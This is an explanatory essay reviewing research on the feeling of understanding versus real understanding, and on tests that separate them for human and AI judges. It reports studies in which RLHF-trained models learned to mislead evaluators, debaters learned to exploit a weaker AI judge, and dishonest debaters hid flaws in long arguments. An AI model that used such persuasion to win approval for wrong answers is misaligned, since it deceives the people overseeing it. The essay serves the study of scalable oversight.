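### Explanations that improve understanding

People can also misunderstand an informative explanation by using it to answer questions it does not address. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of an AI system that assessed requests for a higher credit-card limit. One type of explanation was a curve showing how an applicant's predicted chance of approval would change if one fact about them were different. Some participants used features of these curves to judge which facts mattered most in the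 system's decision, although the curves could not show this.

Participants generally understood what the explanations contained. When they needed information that was missing, they often made a plausible guess without realising they were guessing. More explanations, from either a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. An additional explanation may answer a person's next question without showing them that they misread the previous explanation.

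Xuan and colleagues then designed a chatbot that tells people when and why an explanation can't answer their question, and gives them another that can. In a test with 316 people, those who used it were significantly better at recognising conclusions that the explanations did not support. This is a narrow test of understanding, since a person can know the limits of an explanation without being able to predict what the AI system will do.

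Explanations can also improve people's decisions without helping them understand the AI system. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate house prices with the help of an AI system. Some received no explanation of its predictions, and others received one of three kinds. One kind described how a house would have to differ for the system to predict a higher price, with a range for each feature, such as 15 to 30 more square metres.

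People who received these ranges made significantly better estimates than those who received no explanation, which Röber and colleagues interpret as better understanding of the AI system. But participants could see the system's prediction while they made their estimates, and they tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the system. They could therefore have improved their estimates by staying closer to its predictions, without understanding how it made them.

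The next part of the experiment was a better test of understanding. Participants saw only the facts about a house and had to predict the price the system would give. Those who had received explanations did not predict significantly better than those who had not.

Finally, participants chose whether to use the system's estimate or their own. Those who had seen the ranges chose the system's estimate more often than those who had seen no explanation, at least when they had all the facts about the house. But the ranges had not made them better at predicting what the system would do. Relying more on the system helps as long as it is more accurate than they are, but it could make them more likely to follow the system when it is wrong.

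## How judges respond to convincing arguments for wrong answers

An AI system can support a wrong answer with a convincing argument. Four claims together suggest that judges will sometimes accept such an answer:

1. Some features of an argument raise the sense of understanding without raising understanding.
2. Training an AI system on judges' approval strengthens those features, whether or not the argument is sound.
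3. Judges decide partly by their sense of understanding.
4. Nothing in the usual procedure shows when that sense is mistaken.

If all four claims are true, judges will accept some unsound arguments that they feel they understand. The claims don't establish how many such arguments judges will accept or how well judges do otherwise. The physics videos already support the first claim, because students felt they had understood the false video as well as the correct one. Whether a procedure exposes the mistake depends on what judges have to do. Experiments with judges still have to test whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing and whether judges go by the feeling of having understood.

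### Training on approval

Asking people to rate every answer during training would take too long, so developers usually train a reward model, an AI system that predicts what people would approve of, to score the answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested its effect on two small language models by having people judge answers the models gave before and after the training.

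One model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. They could consult the passage, but at nearly 4,000 words it was too long to read in that time. The researchers trained this model twice, once with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar answers and once with one based on users' general preferences between chatbot answers. The other model wrote computer programs, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. This model's reward depended on whether its programs passed two simple tests, much like the ones evaluators tended to write.

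| Task | Rise in approval | Mistaken judgments, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from similar judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after training, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. The evaluators were not trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. When the researchers rewarded the models for correct answers instead, the remaining wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

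Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the set-up may explain much of that paper's result. The training code cut the passages so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the model could not have found the answer in the remaining text. The reward models did not receive the passage at all, so they could not recognise the right answer. Under these conditions, the model could learn little except how to sound right.

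Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences but gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Training now raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

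Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three training runs and did not repeat the human evaluations. The people in the original experiment did accept more wrong answers, but we can't tell from this how often ordinary training would have the same effect. Chandna and colleagues agree that, in general, training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

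Once their repairs gave the reward model the information it needed to recognise a correct answer, training on approval improved the answers. This suggests that the problem is likely when a judge cannot work out the answer and has no source to check it against, because that judge is in much the same position as a reward model without the passage.

Training can also make a system both more accurate and more misleading. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent experiment in which AI systems were trained to win debates before a weaker AI judge. The systems became more accurate on mathematical problems, but they also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another experiment from 2026, debate led to less of this exploitation than standard training on an AI system's feedback.

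### Whether judges go by the feeling

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge an AI system's answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

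One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the system's reasoning trace (the text it generates while working towards an answer), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. The last two columns of the table give discriminability (d′) and the criterion (c), both calculated from the acceptance rates. The criterion is lower when people accept answers more readily.

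| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right, but their figures support a weaker claim. People who read a trace accepted more right answers than those who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only about four percentage points. With 25 people in each group, each percentage is based on about a hundred judgments and could easily be off by ten points, so even the differences in d′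 may be due to chance.

After judging each answer, people in the experiment said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI system reached it. Those who found a trace helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers, compared with 35.6% among those who didn't. Their judgments were also less accurate, at 55.8% compared with 66.7%.

Based on the published percentages, when people found the trace helpful, they accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones. People were more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when they felt they understood.

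This fits the claim that judges decide by the feeling, but doesn't prove it. People rated the trace after they had judged the answer, so they may have called it helpful because they already believed the answer. The researchers also didn't control who found a trace helpful. And the feeling sometimes went with being right. Among people who read arguments for and against, those who found them helpful were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the rest.

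*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found in an exploratory analysis that people followed an AI system's predictions more often when the predictions were right than when they were wrong, and that this difference was larger when people saw no explanation. Explanations made people follow the predictions more often, but much of the increase came from following wrong ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

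People judge an explanation better when they have something to check it against. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants read a claim, documents about it and an AI system's verdict on whether it was true, sometimes with an explanation. They could use the verdict or decide to do more research. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that participants were much more likely to follow the system when it was right than when it was wrong. Some compared its explanations with the documents, and one wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." The experiment used only eight claims, so the result might differ with others.

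### Learning which adviser to trust

A judge who works with the same AI system for a while might learn how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. People first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. In the first two experiments they got 49% right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers.

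In the first three experiments, the adviser was an AI system instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. It was right on all of the first four questions for some people and wrong on all four for others. On the fifth, it always argued against the person's own answer. The table shows how often people then switched to the adviser's answer.

| Experiment | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
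|---|---|---|
| First: people unsure of their answer, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Second: people unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Third: people sure of a correct answer, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Third: people sure of a correct answer, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

People who were told the correct answer after each discussion trusted the adviser less if it had been wrong. Without this feedback, people followed an adviser that had been wrong four times about as readily as one that had been right four times. In the third experiment, people initially answered the fifth question correctly and were on average 95% confident. Nearly half of those who had received bad advice without feedback still abandoned their correct answer.

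The discussions also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Confidence differs somewhat from a sense of understanding, since a person can trust an adviser's conclusion without following the reasons. But the argument itself seems to have mattered. In the third experiment, people who received only a message stating the adviser's favoured answer switched on the fifth question 17% of the time, compared with 42% after a discussion.

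People who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying hard thinking were the best at resisting the advisers. The same trait hardly predicted who would be impressed by pseudo-profound statements. But resistance alone does not make someone a good judge, because a person who ignores all advice also ignores good advice.

Jones and colleagues found that trust in an adviser started high and fell only when feedback revealed mistakes. They had expected it to start low and grow as the adviser proved reliable. A judge who cannot work out the answers and never learns them later gets no feedback that would reveal the adviser's mistakes.

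### One adviser or two

In a debate, the judge hears an opponent's objections as well as one adviser's argument. Carro and colleagues recount that early experiments on debate had mixed results. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The debates helped weaker judges find the right answer, and optimising the debaters for persuasiveness helped them further. We would expect the opposite if persuasiveness only made wrong answers more convincing. But Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that when debaters had no extra information, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered without one.

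More recent experiments have compared debate with a lone adviser who is right half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 in 896 sessions, half with a debate and half with a lone adviser. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. The judges could question the AI systems, which could cite relevant sources.

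Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a lone adviser it went from 61.4% to 60.0%, which looks like almost no effect. Separating the sessions by whether the adviser was right shows two large effects that cancelled out:

| Lone adviser's position | Sessions | Judges correct before | Judges correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 230 | 61% | 37% |

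The adviser made judges much readier to agree with it, but not much better at telling when it was right. Counting agreement as acceptance, their response criterion (c) fell from about zero to −0.66, while their sensitivity (d′) rose only from 0.58 to 0.67. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0 points with a lone adviser and 9.9 points with a debate.

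Debate's advantage over a lone adviser was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views. For sceptical judges, the advantage was only 4.7 points and was not statistically significant.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger study with 507 people and newer AI systems. Each person took part in one session, and the claims concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to only 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower.

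In this experiment, people who read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only about a quarter of their judgments were that confident. Confidence can therefore be some indication of accuracy once a judge has heard the other side, which matches what Palod and colleagues found for arguments on both sides.

### AI systems as judges

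AI systems that grade other systems' answers can also be swayed by convincing arguments. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 AI judges on answers to questions about images, including medical scans and charts. Each judge saw the image, the question and an answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. Only the explanation given with the answer varied, so any change in the verdict came from it.

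The main test used 180 questions, 96 with wrong answers and 84 with right ones. An AI system, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote the answers and the explanations. Some explanations were plain justifications, some were the reasoning the system produced along with its answer, and some used one of 41 persuasive approaches.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
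| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 |
| Reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 |

When answers came with an explanation, the judges rejected 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points fewer of the wrong ones. They also rejected fewer of the right ones, so their accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. The criterion c moved clearly towards acceptance, while d′ showed no clear change on average. Looking only at accuracy would have missed most of the effect, as with the lone advisers on COVID-19. A developer who used these judges to measure a model's performance would also have overestimated it.

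Adding a plausible explanation to wrong answers led a judge to accept 36% to 39% of those it had called "definitely incorrect" when they came without one. Deliberate persuasion was no more effective than a plain justification, and approaches with more persuasive rhetoric were no more effective than those with less.

The effect of explanations varied widely between judges. When the eight open-source models saw explanations, their rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points. For the six commercial models, it fell by only about 2 to 5 points on average, and it rose for two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. But the commercial models rejected only 37% of wrong answers without explanations, so their rate had less room to fall. The researchers also ran them at their lowest reasoning settings, so they might do better with more time to reason. When the researchers asked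 judges to reason before giving a verdict, explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers.

Generic text with no details about the question shifted c slightly towards rejection, by 0.08, while an explanation taken from a different question shifted it much further, by 0.95. The judges were therefore responding to specific support for the answer, not merely to text that looked like an explanation.

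The generic text was not very convincing to people either. Four human raters scored how well each text read as reasoning for its answer, and they gave the generic text 1.96 out of 5 and the plausible explanations about 4.5. A more convincing empty explanation might have more effect. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, for example, circular explanations satisfied people as much as informative ones.

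Being able to answer a question only partly protected the judges from accepting a wrong answer. On 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly on their own. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers given without an explanation, but 77% when the answers came with a persuasive argument. The effect persisted when another AI system wrote the explanations, when the images were of lower quality, and on a separate set of 120 questions.

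Cai and colleagues tried five extra instructions on ten of the judges. Compared with explanations alone, telling judges to be conservative about accepting an answer raised the average rejection of wrong answers by 25%, the largest increase. Telling them to work out their own answer first was next, at 13%. These increases are relative, so a 25% rise would take a judge from rejecting 30% of wrong answers to rejecting 37.5%. The effect of telling judges to be conservative ranged from a rise of 22.7 percentage points for one judge to a drop of 1.0 point for another.

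Debate does not reliably make AI judges more accurate. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-source model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A judge that starts out mostly right has more correct answers that a well-argued case for the wrong answer could change, but this does not fully explain the results, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at about the same level.

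### AI systems and pseudo-profound statements

Text with no specific content did not sway the judges that Cai and colleagues tested, but an older experiment seems to conflict with that result. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023), Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues gave GPT-4 and several smaller models the pseudo-profound statements that Pennycook and colleagues had used. GPT-4 rated the statements' profundity at 3.70 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.56 from people.

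GPT-4 rated pseudo-profound statements, mundane statements and motivational quotations all higher than people did, by similar amounts. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a bias toward high ratings than an inability to tell the kinds of sentence apart. Most of the other models overrated the pseudo-profound statements in particular. The exception, Tk-Instruct, gave low ratings to everything, including the quotations.

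Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step did not significantly change its ratings. Showing it a few rated examples beforehand lowered its ratings of pseudo-profound statements to about the human level, without significantly changing its ratings of the other sentences. This suggests that GPT-4 could distinguish empty sentences from meaningful ones but lacked information about the standard the researchers had in mind. Similarly, some human participants may have taken the instructions to imply that every sentence had some depth.

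Training on human approval may also make models rate statements more highly. A version of Llama 2 with this training gave higher ratings to every kind of statement than a version without it. But this compares only one pair of models, and all the models in the experiment are now old.

The two experiments set different tasks, so their results need not conflict. A model rating a sentence's profundity has no correct answer to compare its rating with. A judge of an answer about an image can check whether the text supports that answer, and generic text plainly doesn't. So leniency towards "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" is poor evidence of how an AI system will judge a specific argument.

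### How an argument differs from a random sentence

The same caution applies to people. Much of the research on the feeling of understanding uses meaningless sentences, and there are three reasons to expect people to judge arguments better than they judge those sentences.

A judge can check the steps of an argument. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, when the AI adviser gave reasons for its answers to the first four questions, people without feedback switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. When it only stated its answer, they switched 25% and 32% of the time, so hearing the reasons seems to have helped people recognise the better answer. But they were confident about these questions. In the first two experiments, people had little confidence about the fifth question, and the adviser was about equally persuasive whether it was right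 or wrong. The steps are of little use to a judge who doesn't know enough to check them, and a time limit can also make them hard to check, as with the evaluators who had three minutes for a long passage.

People who rate random sentences also have no stake in being right, and may go along with the researchers. A judge whose decision has consequences may take more care. But small payments do not seem to be enough. The people who judged exam answers earned a bonus for each correct judgment, and the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment received $3 for a correct judgment about a passage and $1.50 for a mistaken one. Both groups still accepted many wrong answers. They were online workers and students judging questions that did not matter to them, so professionals who are responsible for the result could behave differently.

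Finally, true claims may be easier to argue for. One hope behind debate is that a lie needs further lies to support it, and an opponent has to expose only one of them. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared human advisers with an AI system, GPT-5, using questions on which the judges were confident and received feedback. On the fifth question, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%, respectively.

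The AI system was more persuasive than human advisers whether it argued for a right or a wrong answer, but truth seems to have made less difference to its success. People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, was about 0.8 with human advisers and 0.4 with the AI system, though the experiment was too small to establish that this difference is real. Human advisers did worst when they argued for a wrong answer they had earlier rejected, persuading only 26% of people, compared with 43% when they argued for a wrong answer they had originally chosen. Perhaps people argue less well for what they don't believe. If AI systems don't have this handicap, judges who are used to noticing when a person is unconvinced will have one less clue that an answer is wrong.

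## Tests that tell real understanding from the feeling of it

Suppose an AI system argues that a cancer screening programme adds two years to patients' lives. Patients whose cancer the programme found lived an average of seven years after diagnosis, while patients who saw a doctor because of symptoms lived five. The system attributes the difference to earlier treatment, since screening finds tumours sooner.

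The argument is easy to follow, but its evidence doesn't support its conclusion. Suppose a patient will die at 70 whatever her doctors do. She lives for five years after diagnosis if symptoms reveal her cancer at 65, and for seven if screening finds it at 63. The extra two years come only from learning of her illness earlier, an effect statisticians call lead-time bias.

A judge who has never heard of lead-time bias may well feel they understand the argument. To find out whether they do, someone has to give them a task that requires understanding, such as making a prediction or locating an error.

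### Explaining the argument back

The simplest test is to ask the judge to explain the argument step by step without looking at it. A judge who passes remembers the steps but may only be repeating them, as students could after the false physics video. For example, a judge might accurately summarize a bad argument by saying that early detection leads to early treatment and so to longer life. An examiner would learn more by asking when the seven years begin.

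Theoretical computer scientists are trying a version of this test on a large scale. For its 2027 meeting, STOC, one of their leading conferences, requires every paper to come with a video in which an author explains the results and the ideas behind the proofs. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The committee fears that some speakers will be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers. Huiberts (2026) recalls in *The STOC Video* that STOC has asked authors for videos since 2020, at first because of COVID. Reviewers can now use the videos to decide which papers to accept.

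STOC's *Call for Papers* also lets authors use AI to write their papers if they disclose any substantial use, but it limits each person to five submissions. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, after about 800 in each of the previous two years, and STOC lists 1,665.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* set the video length at 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may prepare their slides with AI, but one of them has to appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, though they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. If the 99 committee members divided up the videos and watched each one once, they would each spend about six to eight hours watching.

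A recorded talk is a fairly weak test of understanding, because an author can rehearse a script that an AI system wrote, and nobody can interrupt. Live questions are harder to prepare for. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a group of theory faculty who want departments to test more thoroughly whether job candidates understand their own papers, for example with a "chalk talk" at the board.

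*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár et al., 2026) tested written questions as a measure of understanding. Each of 31 researchers had 15 minutes to answer eight questions about one of their own papers and another 15 minutes for eight about an unfamiliar paper. An AI system wrote the questions and graded the answers. Some questions asked for the reason behind a choice that the paper did not explain, and others asked when the method would fail. The average score was 49.7 out of 100 on people's own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. A randomly chosen score on a person's own paper would be higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time.

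One participant had asked an AI system to explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand, and scored 1.3. Another prepared for five minutes and scored 50.6, close to the 53.1 they got on their own paper, because the unfamiliar one was in their research area. The participants received the unfamiliar paper only a day ahead and had little reason to study it. Someone whose career depended on passing would prepare more, so the test would probably separate authors from impostors less well in real use. This is less of a problem when testing judges of arguments, because we want them to study an argument until they can answer hard questions about it.

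People can also fail these tests despite understanding the material. Most participants were unsure how much detail the grader expected, and one lost marks when explaining something they had devised themselves. Payan and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of genuine authors would fail even at the best cut-off.

An AI judge may explain a concept well and still be unable to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven language models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to recognise or produce examples of them. A correct definition is usually a fair sign that a person can use a concept, but it was a poorer sign in these models, which are now old. An AI judge's explanation therefore needs a follow-up question that makes the judge apply what it has explained.

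### Predicting new cases

A judge who understands how an AI system reaches its answers should be able to predict its answers to new questions. Baer and colleagues used this test, called simulatability, with highlighted graphs, and researchers have since applied it to language models that produce written explanations of their answers.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Each person saw the model's answer to one question, such as whether all birds fly, and predicted its answer to a related one, such as whether some birds fly. They did this first without the model's explanation and then with it. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

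That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference that chance could easily produce. Some of the added confidence may have come from considering each question twice. The explanations also sometimes misled people. One participant read that the model had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, inferred that it would call police work dangerous, and so abandoned a correct prediction.

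The results were better when AI systems made the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, collected explanations from 18 language models that had answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted the answers for similar patients, with and without the explanations. To compare models that were easy and hard to predict, Mayne and colleagues divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

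gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of the 30 points available. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. By the same formula, the people in Hong and Roth's experiment gained about 5%, although the questions and the models were different.

A judge who knows the right answers can pass this test without understanding the system, as long as the system is usually right. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found signs of this when an AI judge predicted how three models would answer questions about a passage. Reading a model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. But Llama 3's reasoning added 24 points when the judge predicted Llama 3 itself and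 still added 18 on average when it predicted the other two models. Most of the benefit therefore came from clues about the passage, not about how Llama 3 in particular worked.

Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanation helped more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, so explanations carry some information about the specific system. The test is most informative when the system gets the question wrong, or when it uses an invented rule like Baer and colleagues', because general knowledge is then little help.

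Hong and Roth also separated fluency from content. They identified the sentence in the passage that had most influenced a model's answer. Quoting that sentence in a stiff template improved the judge's predictions by 10 to 17 points, but having an AI system rewrite the same evidence as a smoother explanation improved them by only about 2. The rewriting may have lost details the judge needed.

### Changing one part

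An examiner can also change only one premise or part and ask what follows. In the screening argument, the examiner might ask what the survival figures would be if treatment did nothing. A judge who has only absorbed the argument will expect the two-year gap to disappear, while one who understands it will say that the gap could stay the same, and so can't show that treatment worked.

Someone could pass by learning to say "lead-time bias" whenever screening comes up. The examiner can catch this by making another change, so that researchers choose at random who is invited to screening and count deaths among everyone in both groups over the same period. The date of diagnosis then no longer affects the comparison, so anyone who still objects to lead-time bias has learned the phrase without understanding it.

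The same kind of question can expose a faulty explanation. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. The model chose to stay on course and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve into the men. A judge who understood the stated principle perfectly would have wrongly predicted that it would stay on course. About 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

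Isaac Newton's mistake about dice shows why a correct prediction isn't enough to demonstrate understanding. Samuel Pepys asked him which was most likely: at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. Newton correctly calculated that it was the first. His verbal explanation was that a player who needs only one six wins whenever a six comes up, while a player who needs two may throw a six and win nothing. The same reasoning applies to throwing fours with four-sided dice, but there the order of likelihood is reversed.

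| Throw needed | Chance with six-sided dice | Chance with four-sided dice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the highest number, with 6 dice | 66.5% | 82.2% |
| At least two, with 12 dice | 61.9% | 84.2% |
| At least three, with 18 dice | 59.7% | 86.5% |

Shiffrin and colleagues use Newton's case to argue that successful predictions make scientists wrongly feel they have found the cause. They think illusions of understanding are nearly universal in science, because every explanation is incomplete and scientists rarely notice how incomplete. Mathematical models can strengthen the illusion because their predictions are so precise.

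In a reply, *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) objects that an incomplete explanation is not an illusion if the scientist knows its limits. He would keep the word for cases such as when scientists ignore evidence against their explanation. He also thinks formal models help expose illusions, because writing a theory as equations brings out its hidden assumptions. Preregistration helps too, because scientists who record their predictions before they see the data cannot quietly adjust the theory afterwards.

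Newton's case supports both sides. A preregistered prediction about six-sided dice would have come true and made his explanation look sound. But anyone who tried to turn the explanation into a formula would have noticed that it leaves out the probability of rolling a six. Heck agrees that fitting the data well does not show that a model is correct, and recommends testing it under new conditions, which here means changing the dice.

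### Restating and denying a sentence

Someone who can't tell whether a sentence means anything can restate it in plain words, negate it, and ask what would make it false. The table applies these three tests to an item from the Bullshit Receptivity scale and to one of the motivational quotations that Pennycook and colleagues used.

| | "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" | "A river cuts through a rock, not because of its power but its persistence" |
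|---|---|---|
| In plain words | Perhaps that interpreting a painting makes it lovelier, or that leaving it a mystery does | A weak force can do in a long time what it could not do quickly, so keep trying |
| Denied | "Hidden meaning does not transform unparalleled abstract beauty" sounds about as deep | "A river cuts through a rock because of its power" is a rival claim that someone might defend |
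| What would make it false | The sentence gives no indication | A gorge that one violent flood cut |

One such gorge formed in 2002, when a flood in Texas cut through limestone in about three days, so the quotation is not always true of rivers. That error shows the quotation means something, because a sentence can be wrong only if it makes a claim.

A fluent reader can pass this test by inventing a meaning, as Craig Dalton did for "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", and an AI system can do so for almost any sentence. Having two people who know the field restate the sentence separately is a partial safeguard. If their versions have nothing in common, at least one of them has probably invented the meaning. The test is based mainly on philosophers' arguments, and researchers have not yet shown experimentally how reliably it separates empty sentences from difficult ones.

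Asking what a statement implies can still be useful within a longer argument. For example, an AI system might write that a model is safe because its values form a coherent whole. If the system can add that the model would therefore refuse a dangerous request however the user worded it, a judge can check that claim. If it can't add any such implication, the judge can delete the sentence and see whether the rest still supports the conclusion.

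### Planting errors

An examiner who wants a score can mix sound arguments with ones that contain known errors. Suppose a judge reads ten sound arguments about screening and ten unsound ones, of which five contain arithmetic errors and five count survival from the date of diagnosis, as the AI system did. The judge catches all five arithmetic errors but only one of the others. A total score of six out of ten would hide that the judge checks arithmetic carefully but does not understand lead time.

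The examiner also has to count how many sound arguments the judge rejects, because discriminability (d′) depends on both kinds of mistake. Measuring d′ well takes many arguments, because a judge who catches eight errors out of ten might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

Asking people to find errors they can look up shows very little about their understanding. Some of the questions by Payan and colleagues asked which of four versions of a claim matched the paper. Participants could search the text for the answer, and several told the researchers so. On these questions alone, a randomly chosen score on a person's own paper would be higher than one on an unfamiliar paper only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Leaving these questions out raised the figure for the whole test from 90% to 93%.

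Airport software routinely adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Similarly, someone who plants errors in an AI system's work can estimate how many real ones remain after a judge has checked it. If the judge catches eight of ten planted errors and also finds four real ones, there were probably about five real ones, so about one remains. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

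That assumption is doubtful for AI arguments. An examiner tends to plant errors that people already know how to recognise, whereas a system trained on judges' approval may learn to make the errors that judges miss. The best test material would be arguments the system produced that convinced judges until someone found the flaw. Judges who know about the test may also be more suspicious, and so catch more errors, than in ordinary work, where errors are rarer.

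### Letting an opponent ask the questions

The questions about screening so far came from an examiner who knew the flaw, whereas in a debate an opponent looks for it. The opponent could ask the AI system when the seven years begin, and the judge would hear the answer. A judge who then decides correctly and can say which answer settled the matter has probably understood something. A correct decision alone doesn't show understanding, because the judge may have preferred the more skilful debater.

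In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that in debates they had organised between people, a dishonest debater could use a term vaguely and settle its meaning only after hearing the objection. Their remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can make the opponent specify what they meant. With AI systems, the debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate that hasn't seen the objection.

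Barnes and Christiano also found a problem that cross-examination doesn't solve. A dishonest debater can give an argument with so many steps that neither side knows where the flaw is. Similarly, we can show that a number isn't prime without finding its divisors. If a number n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For 15 the remainder is 4, so 15 isn't prime. For a number with a thousand digits, a computer can do this calculation quickly, but finding the divisors may be practically impossible.

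Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, splits the possible divisors into a thousand ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no actual divisor. The honest debater knows from the remainder that at least one of these claims is false, but cannot say which. If the judge checks a single range, the chance of picking a false claim may be only one in a thousand.

Here the honest debater could win by showing the judge the remainder. The problem is serious when the honest debater's reason is too difficult for the judge to check. Saying that there must be a mistake somewhere is not enough, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, sound argument.

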